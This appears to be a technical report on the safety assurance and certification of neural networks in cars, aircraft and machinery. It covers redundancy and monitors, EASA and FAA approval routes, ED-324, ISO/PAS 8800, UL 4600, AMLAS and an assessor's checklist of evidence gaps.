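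Separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on the photographs of CIFAR-10. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together. The correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs when both networks had the same training data, structure and method of choosing the starting weights. It was still 0.58 and 0.65 when all three differed. Separate training data accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

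In the separately trained pairs, each letter network was wrong about 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 1% of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies 6.5%. Among the eighth of the images on which the networks were most certain, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, so comparing two networks would miss most of their confident errors. Some of these errors could come from images with wrong labels, which no network could get right.

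Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation between the networks' failures down to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving each network a different view of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the failures were still far from independent. They call their results preliminary, and these do not apply directly to cameras, radars and laser scanners. It is also unclear whether the correlation would stay at 0.58 when failures are rare. If it did, and each network failed once in 10,000 images, adding a second network would prevent only about 42% of the failures.

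Testing cannot easily show that the correlation is low enough. The researchers calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about conventional software.

### Dividing a safety requirement

ISO 26262 gives designers formal credit for redundancy through decomposition. Suppose the requirement "the car shall not hit an obstacle in its lane" is rated ASIL D. The engineers would proceed as follows:

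1. They write two requirements, each sufficient on its own. The driving network shall brake in time, and the radar monitor shall brake in time.
2. They assign the levels. The standard allows ASIL B for both elements, or ASIL D for the monitor and ordinary quality management for the network.
3. They search for anything that could disable both elements, such as a shared computer, clock, power supply or radar.
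4. They remove these common causes or develop the shared part to ASIL D. The switch that gives the monitor priority over the network always belongs in this group.

If the network and the monitor are each assigned ASIL B, the network must still meet ASIL B, which involves most of the difficulties already described. Assigning ASIL D to the monitor avoids this, but the monitor must then prevent the hazard on its own. This is feasible for large obstacles straight ahead, but not for red lights unless the monitor can recognise them.

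Authorities have also been unwilling to lower the rigour they demand of a network just because a monitor supervises it.

### Storing the network's mistakes in advance

A safety net corrects the network's errors before the product enters service. The method requires a known right answer for every input, which the tables behind collision-avoidance systems such as ACAS Xu provide. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applies it to two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres.

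The developers train networks to reproduce the table. They then run the networks on every input in the table and store each input that gives a wrong answer, along with the correct answer. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest input in the table and looks for that input among the stored ones. If it finds a match, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

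| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Answers the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored mistakes | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

Both systems fit into the 512 MB that a current flight management computer has, whereas the original table needs about 4 GB. The DLR team estimates that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). The running times come from a workstation, but the aircraft needs only one answer per second.

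Since the developers check every input, they don't have to estimate how the network behaves on unseen ones. They can let it memorise the table, which engineers normally try to prevent. An inaccurate network is as safe as an accurate one, but it needs more memory to store its errors.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in the table. The horizontal system uses 41 values for each angle, about one every nine degrees, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet, a shift that large misplaces the aircraft by nearly 1,600 feet. An earlier version of the method used a verifier to cover the regions between the table's values, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to the closest approach. In both versions, the system reproduces any mistakes in the table.

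According to the DLR study, its storage sizes are a poor guide to those of a production system. Its horizontal model fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and has 53,792 inputs per network, while the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion. At the same error rate and in the same storage format, the errors of a single network would take up nearly 900 MB. The method cannot be used for a camera, because nobody can list all possible images or look up the right answers.

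### False alarms and missing safe states

A monitor that can brake the car can also brake it when there is no hazard. If it checks the road 20 times a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car brakes hard without reason about once every 14 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would do so about 72 times a day, and a car behind might not stop in time. Uber had added its one-second braking delay to avoid this kind of false braking.

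Engineers can require several detections in a row before the system acts. Two extra checks remove most random errors and take 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. They don't help if a bridge registers on the radar as an obstacle, because it will probably do so in every reading.

Voting between channels also involves a compromise. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 and reports a false obstacle on one in 1,000 stretches of clear road, all independently:

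| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an obstacle | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two channels do | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| At least two of three channels do | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 330,000 |

Three channels give good results on both counts, but they cost more, and a shared cause would again spoil the figures.

A car's backup can brake, and a stopped car is usually safe, except in places such as a level crossing or the fast lane of a motorway. Engineers can often plan for these cases, for example by having the backup steer to the hard shoulder. An aircraft can't stop in the air. Auto GCAS can still be simple because its manoeuvre takes only a moment and the pilot then resumes control. A backup for an aircraft without a pilot can't be as simple, because it has to be able to fly and land the aircraft.

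How serious a wrong output is depends on what the network does. If a network that recommends a cruising altitude gives implausible advice, a monitor can suppress the advice and the pilot can continue without it. A network that continuously stabilises a drone needs a backup that takes over within a fraction of a second and keeps working.

### Redundancy in Baidu's Apollo

Baidu's Apollo partly follows these patterns in its perception system. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes separate Apollo modules for cameras, radars and laser scanners. Each module detects, classifies and tracks obstacles on its own, and a probabilistic algorithm then merges the results. The laser module uses a neural network, while the radar supplies finished detections. The channels use different sensors, but an error in the merging step can affect all of them.

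Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, assessed this design for use on a Dutch highway. According to their published data, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), they examined Apollo 7.0 for a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270. They described the operational design domain, identified hazards and rated their risks, and set safety goals. They then used fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, to derive goals for each component, and turned those goals into requirements. They searched Apollo's documents and code for design decisions that met each requirement.

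They arrived at 58 requirements, of which the design met 38. It met every requirement for traditional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning, which account for all 20 failures. The assessment shows whether the design provides for a safety measure, not whether the measure works on the road.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes how perception errors affected Apollo in simulation. In one test, Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost her for a few frames and planned a new path without accounting for her. It detected her again too late to avoid a collision. In another test, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. An independent braking monitor might have prevented the collision, since it doesn't depend on the planner's list of objects. It could not have prevented the needless stop, because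 it can apply the brakes but not release them.

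## Getting approval: what authorities and assessors accept

Engineers need to know which test reports and proofs an authority or assessor will accept before they submit them. Developers of ordinary aircraft software can follow DO-178C, which authorities have long recognised. No standard has that status yet for neural networks, so aviation authorities agree with each applicant on what evidence is acceptable. Carmakers have published standards for learned components, but using them is mostly voluntary.

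According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not grant a learned component a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system, so the developers of a network at DAL C have to meet DAL C in full.

### Learning assurance

Ordinary software assurance is meant to find mistakes in requirements and code. With a trained network, the mistakes may be in the data, such as wrong labels, missing night images, or test images also used for training. EASA therefore adds learning assurance, which is planned work to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. The finished network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new data and tolerate disturbances.

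EASA's concept papers divide this into numbered objectives, including:

| Objective | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data meet written criteria for completeness, correctness and labelling |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The network reaches its performance targets on independent data |
| LM-03 | The training software and hardware are identified, and qualified if the applicant relies on them as evidence |
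| LM-04 | A figure limits how much worse the network may perform on new data |
| LM-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour |

LM-04 is the hardest objective to meet with theory alone, because the simplest bounds from learning theory exceed 100% for a network the size of ResNet-50. Applicants typically combine such analysis with extensive tests. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology institute LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA describes the project's aim as finding concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

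The applicant also has to explain the network's outputs, in technical detail for developers and in usable form for pilots. Where nobody can fully explain the internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude almost any network that processes camera images.

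The concept papers are guidance, and EASA states in Issue 02 that they do not guarantee approval. EASA makes their objectives binding on a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant will deal with an issue. For now, it accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA mentioned none when it described its AI work in September 2026.

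These limits already affect designs. EASA notes that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to methods based on explicit rules. Joby Aviation, an electric air taxi developer, uses machine learning for only three functions in its automated flight system, its engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told a conference panel. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) lists them as navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

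### The W-shaped process

The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has built learning assurance into a draft standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The standard adds a second V to the usual V-model, forming a W. The first V produces a trained network, and the second turns it into aircraft software or hardware.

For the network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the process would run roughly as follows:

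1. System engineers carry out the usual safety assessment, assign the assurance level and write the requirements, including a maximum error of 100 kg in stated flight conditions.
2. Data engineers collect flight data, check them against quality criteria and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Developers choose a network structure and train the network.
4. Testers run the trained network on the test set and find a largest error of 92 kg. This completes the first V.
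5. Programmers implement the network from an exact description, following DO-178C for software or DO-254 for electronic hardware.
6. Testers compare the implementation with the trained network and confirm that the two never differ by more than 8 kg on the test set.
7. System engineers test the complete system against the original requirements, which completes the second V.

The sixth step catches errors in the description itself, such as wrong padding, which tests derived from that description would miss. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that developers have to make this comparison on the integrated system, because testing software and hardware items separately cannot show whether the whole system still behaves like the trained network.

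The committee calls the system under assessment a machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more networks and the data processing they need, assessed as a single unit. It may span several software and hardware items or form part of one. This boundary matters because an assessor who examined only the weights would miss a mistake in, for example, the program that shrinks the camera images.

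### What ED-324 covers and when it will appear

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service. That issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. An applicant cannot use it if the safety assessment requires more than DAL C.

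The presentation also addresses whether every wrong classification is a software failure, a question that troubled participants in the Swedish car workshops. The committee treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. On that view, one missed runway sign need not be a defect if the network as a whole stays within its permitted error rate. Someone still has to justify that rate in the safety assessment.

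The committee had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. Its first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. At the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with use cases and supporting information are planned for mid-2027. So is a report on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial, error and reward.

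The draft also leaves out information security, for which the committee is preparing a separate report. Aircraft makers must still address security, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* lists the existing European certification rule and the industry standards that EASA accepts for it, DO-326A and DO-356A. These predate the committee's work on attacks on neural networks. A general European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, covers AI-specific attacks such as poisoned training data, with 13 principles from design to end of life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). It could help structure a security file, but it doesn't set a threshold that a network must meet when, for example, someone has altered a runway marking.

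Once ED-324 is published, the FAA and EASA must each still recognise it, as they did DO-178C, before it becomes an accepted means of compliance. Both have reservations. EASA wants it in time for its own rulemaking and insists that it continue to cover ground systems. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little on evaluating the finished one.

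Tests of the finished network are much more useful at DAL C than at the strictest level. DAL C covers failures with "major" effects, which the European bands allow about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 representative hours without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence. That is about 34 years of continuous flying, which can be split among a fleet of aircraft or a bank of computers replaying recorded flights.

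### European rules in preparation

EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage than its guidance. On 10 November 2025, the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft open to public comment. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

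Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. EASA also needs a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design or air traffic control, and planned it for 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). An applicant in December 2026 can therefore use NPA 2025-07 to anticipate the rules but cannot obtain approval under it.

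Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, AI based on symbols and rules, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. This is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap.

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people play in their operation. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from assurance levels (DALs), which depend on how severe the effects of a failure could be. A system that shows the pilot a runway's position is only Level 1, but it could still need a demanding DAL because a wrong position in fog could cause a crash.

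### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap sets out seven principles, including using existing aviation processes wherever they work and beginning with narrow, low-criticality functions. The agency also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because the designers remain accountable. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience at lower risk.

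When existing rules do not settle a question, the applicant and the FAA use an issue paper. It records the problem, their positions and eventually the agreed method of compliance. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence. For the weight estimator, they lead to questions such as these:

| Characteristic | Question |
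|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the estimates match the known weights in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does the network return inside and outside its operational design domain? |
| Expected error | How large an error should the pilot expect in service? |
| Level of confidence | How good is the estimate, as a statistical figure? |
| Sensitivity | How many kilograms does the estimate change if one sensor reading shifts slightly? |
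| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid range of the inputs? |

These questions suit a function with a few numerical inputs. Data completeness in particular makes little sense for a camera network, because nobody can define the full range of valid images it could receive.

The FAA is also funding research on more critical functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, applies an alternative framework called Overarching Properties, in which the applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the product implements it correctly, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The third argument is difficult to make for a network with millions of weights. The report is research towards an assurance argument, not an approval of a system.

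An applicant who wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare the evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep the technology off aircraft altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects and published model answers for common uses.

### The Collins cruise-level function

The best-documented American case is Recommended Cruise Level, an altitude advisory function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins deliberately chose a modest function. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told the same conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The safety assessment put the function at DAL D, which avoids some of the hardest demands in DO-178C. Level D has 26 objectives, compared with 71 at Level A, and requires neither structural coverage nor traceability from low-level requirements to source code.

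Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that contained three groups of evidence:

- **The network and its use:** its structure, its purpose and the operational design domain in which it has to work.
- **The data and training:** where the data came from, how engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used for training.
- **The results:** tests showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

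After working on the case for more than a year, engineers and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network was only a small part of the software, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

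This is a narrow precedent. The issue paper settles what evidence Collins has to provide, but approving a finished product is a separate step, and there is no public record of that approval. Much of the published account comes from Collins, since Darren Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, works there. Collins's network also avoids most of the problems of a camera network, because the algorithm it replaces supplies correct answers and the pilot can ignore poor advice. A developer of a runway detector could reuse the three groups of evidence but would still have to show that its images represent the runways, weather and light the aircraft will meet.

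### What the car standards add

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains in detail how to develop a trained network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills much of this gap by explaining how to extend the two older standards to AI components, starting from the vehicle's safety requirements.

For a pedestrian detector, a team would derive requirements for the network, such as a maximum miss rate at night. It would then plan the data as carefully as the code, analyse how the network could fail, test it and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document also covers confidence in training frameworks and monitoring after sale. It gives assessors a common set of topics, but the manufacturer still has to derive and defend the permitted miss rate. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must review after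 a few years.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument in which each claim rests on further claims or on evidence. A developer might support the claim that the car stops for pedestrians at night with test results, an analysis of the headlights and proof that the braking monitor has its own power supply. The standard contains long lists of hazards and situations the developer must address or justify omitting. The lists help developers avoid overlooking cases, but they cannot be complete.

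UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking their claims while the system is in service. If cars began illegally passing school buses more often, for example, that would be evidence against the claim that they stop for them. An independent assessor has to review the safety case, but the standard sets no minimum test mileage or universal pass mark.

AMLAS, a free method from the University of York, gives more detailed help with the learned component. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages:

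1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirement that the network must help to meet.
2. Turn that requirement into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep the data for final verification separate.
4. Train the network and justify the main design choices.
5. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
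6. Integrate it and check that the assumptions from the earlier stages hold in the real system.

Each stage produces evidence and a template for part of the safety case. An assessor can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking why 200 images of wheelchair users are enough. Markus Borg and colleagues later applied AMLAS to an emergency brake that stops a car for pedestrians, and published the complete safety case. They developed and tested the brake in a simulator, so the case is a better guide to organising the argument than to how such a brake performs on the road.

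### Reading a certificate

In May 2026 a product that secures a data link received what its announcement presented as the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. The certificate covers no network that detects pedestrians or steers a car, so it is not evidence that assessors now certify driving networks.

An engineer who relies on a supplier's certificate should check these entries:

| Entry | What to check |
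|---|---|
| Object | Does it cover a product, a tool, a development process or a person's training? |
| Standard | Which edition and which parts did the assessor apply? |
| Level | To which safety requirement does the ASIL or DAL refer? |
| Version | Which software release, chip, compiler settings and network operators are included? |
| Conditions | What does the accompanying safety manual leave to the buyer? |
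| Issuer | Has an accreditation body confirmed that the issuer is competent for this standard? |

The conditions attached to a certificate often matter most. Suppliers commonly develop a component before they know which car it will go into, and ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier has to make assumptions about the rest of the car, for example that another component will detect a frozen camera image. If the carmaker does not provide that other component, the certificate no longer supports the carmaker's safety case.

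A processor's safety integrity level can also mislead. A processor developed to ASIL D offers strong protection against chip faults, but none against wrong weights in the network it runs.

### Machinery and the EU's AI law

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, known additional methods can close the gap, or neither is possible. It also classifies the technology by how it is used. In a factory, a neural network that stops a press when a camera shows a hand too close needs far stronger evidence than one that only counts finished parts.

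The ISO/IEC 22440 series develops this report into requirements, guidance and examples. It matters for machinery because the new edition of IEC 61508 will leave most questions about AI to other documents. When a supplier cites the series, the assessor should ask which part and which draft or published version the supplier used. In the meantime, a simpler option for the factory is a conventional light curtain that can stop the press regardless of the network's output, so the safety function does not depend on the network.

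From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require certain safety components that use machine learning to be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The wording refers to "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves, while an authority could reply that training shaped its behaviour. Settling this question only after designing the machine would be risky.

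The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original Act included machinery among these products.

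For cars and aircraft, the Act requires lawmakers to take most of these duties into account in the rules for each sector, rather than applying them directly. NPA 2025-07 is the first result of this requirement in aviation.

### Why driverless cars can operate without certified networks

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA does not approve a car before sale, and no federal standard contains a driving test for software. If a defect appears later, the agency can investigate and order a recall.

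States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits, including a separate one for paid passenger service, while Arizona demands much less. Neither state requires third-party certification of the networks, so Waymo can carry passengers legally without it.

Under the European Union's type approval system, a national authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, usually after tests by an independent organisation called a technical service. EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies this system to fully automated vehicles. The authority audits the company's safety management, examines its safety concept and has the vehicle tested. The regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Test driving alone cannot practically show that a vehicle meets this limit, so manufacturers also need simulation, analysis and evidence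 from similar vehicles.

European approval requires an outside examination before the vehicle carries its first passenger, whereas American regulators rely more on the manufacturer and on intervening afterwards. Regulators in both places judge the vehicle as a whole, so a European approval does not mean that anyone has certified the pedestrian detector separately. The same is true of the anti-lock braking software in an ordinary car.

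### An assessor's checklist

EASA (2026) advised Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to begin with a few basic questions before discussing approval routes. What decision may the system influence, and what should nobody use it for? Is the expected human role realistic when something goes wrong? What access will the authority need to documents and tests? The answers determine how much of the following evidence an assessor should demand:

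| Obstacle | Evidence available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirements | Operational design domain, data requirements and error limits for each condition | A way to show that the list of conditions is complete |
| Untraceable weights | Records linking the delivered network to its data, labels and training runs | A link from weights to safety requirements |
| Weak coverage measures | Coverage of the code and of the operational design domain | A network coverage figure that reliably predicts faults |
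| Corner cases | Independent searches, failures grouped by cause and repeated tests after changes | A reliable count of the cases nobody has found |
| Failure rate | Statistical bounds from representative, independent trials | Practical tests for rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Adversarial inputs | Threat analysis and tailored attacks on the complete system | An agreed attack budget and pass mark |
| Unproven behaviour | Proofs for control networks with few inputs | A formal definition of objects such as pedestrians |
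| Coding rules | MISRA evidence for the inference code, with training frameworks kept out of the product | Source code for many GPU libraries |
| Deployment | Comparison with the trained network, fixed memory and timing analysis on simple processors | Tight time bounds for most GPUs |
| Wrong outputs in service | An independent monitor, a safe fallback and analysis of shared causes | Simple monitors for tasks such as reading traffic lights |
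| Updates | Impact analysis, comparison of old and new versions, and monitoring in service | An agreed way to transfer test evidence to a retrained network |

The last row will matter more as developers seek to improve networks after approval. EASA requires an impact analysis even if only the computer or the development environment changes, and the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Durand would like periodic updates without full recertification, but says regulators and industry still have to define how to do this safely.

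An assessor can use the right-hand column to decide what to ask for next. For the cruise-level function, the old algorithm and the pilot make most of the gaps tolerable. For a pedestrian detector in a driverless car, the assessor can ask for a smaller operational design domain, a lower speed or a monitor with its own sensor. If none of these makes the remaining risk acceptable, the assessor should refuse approval, because more evidence about the training process will not help.
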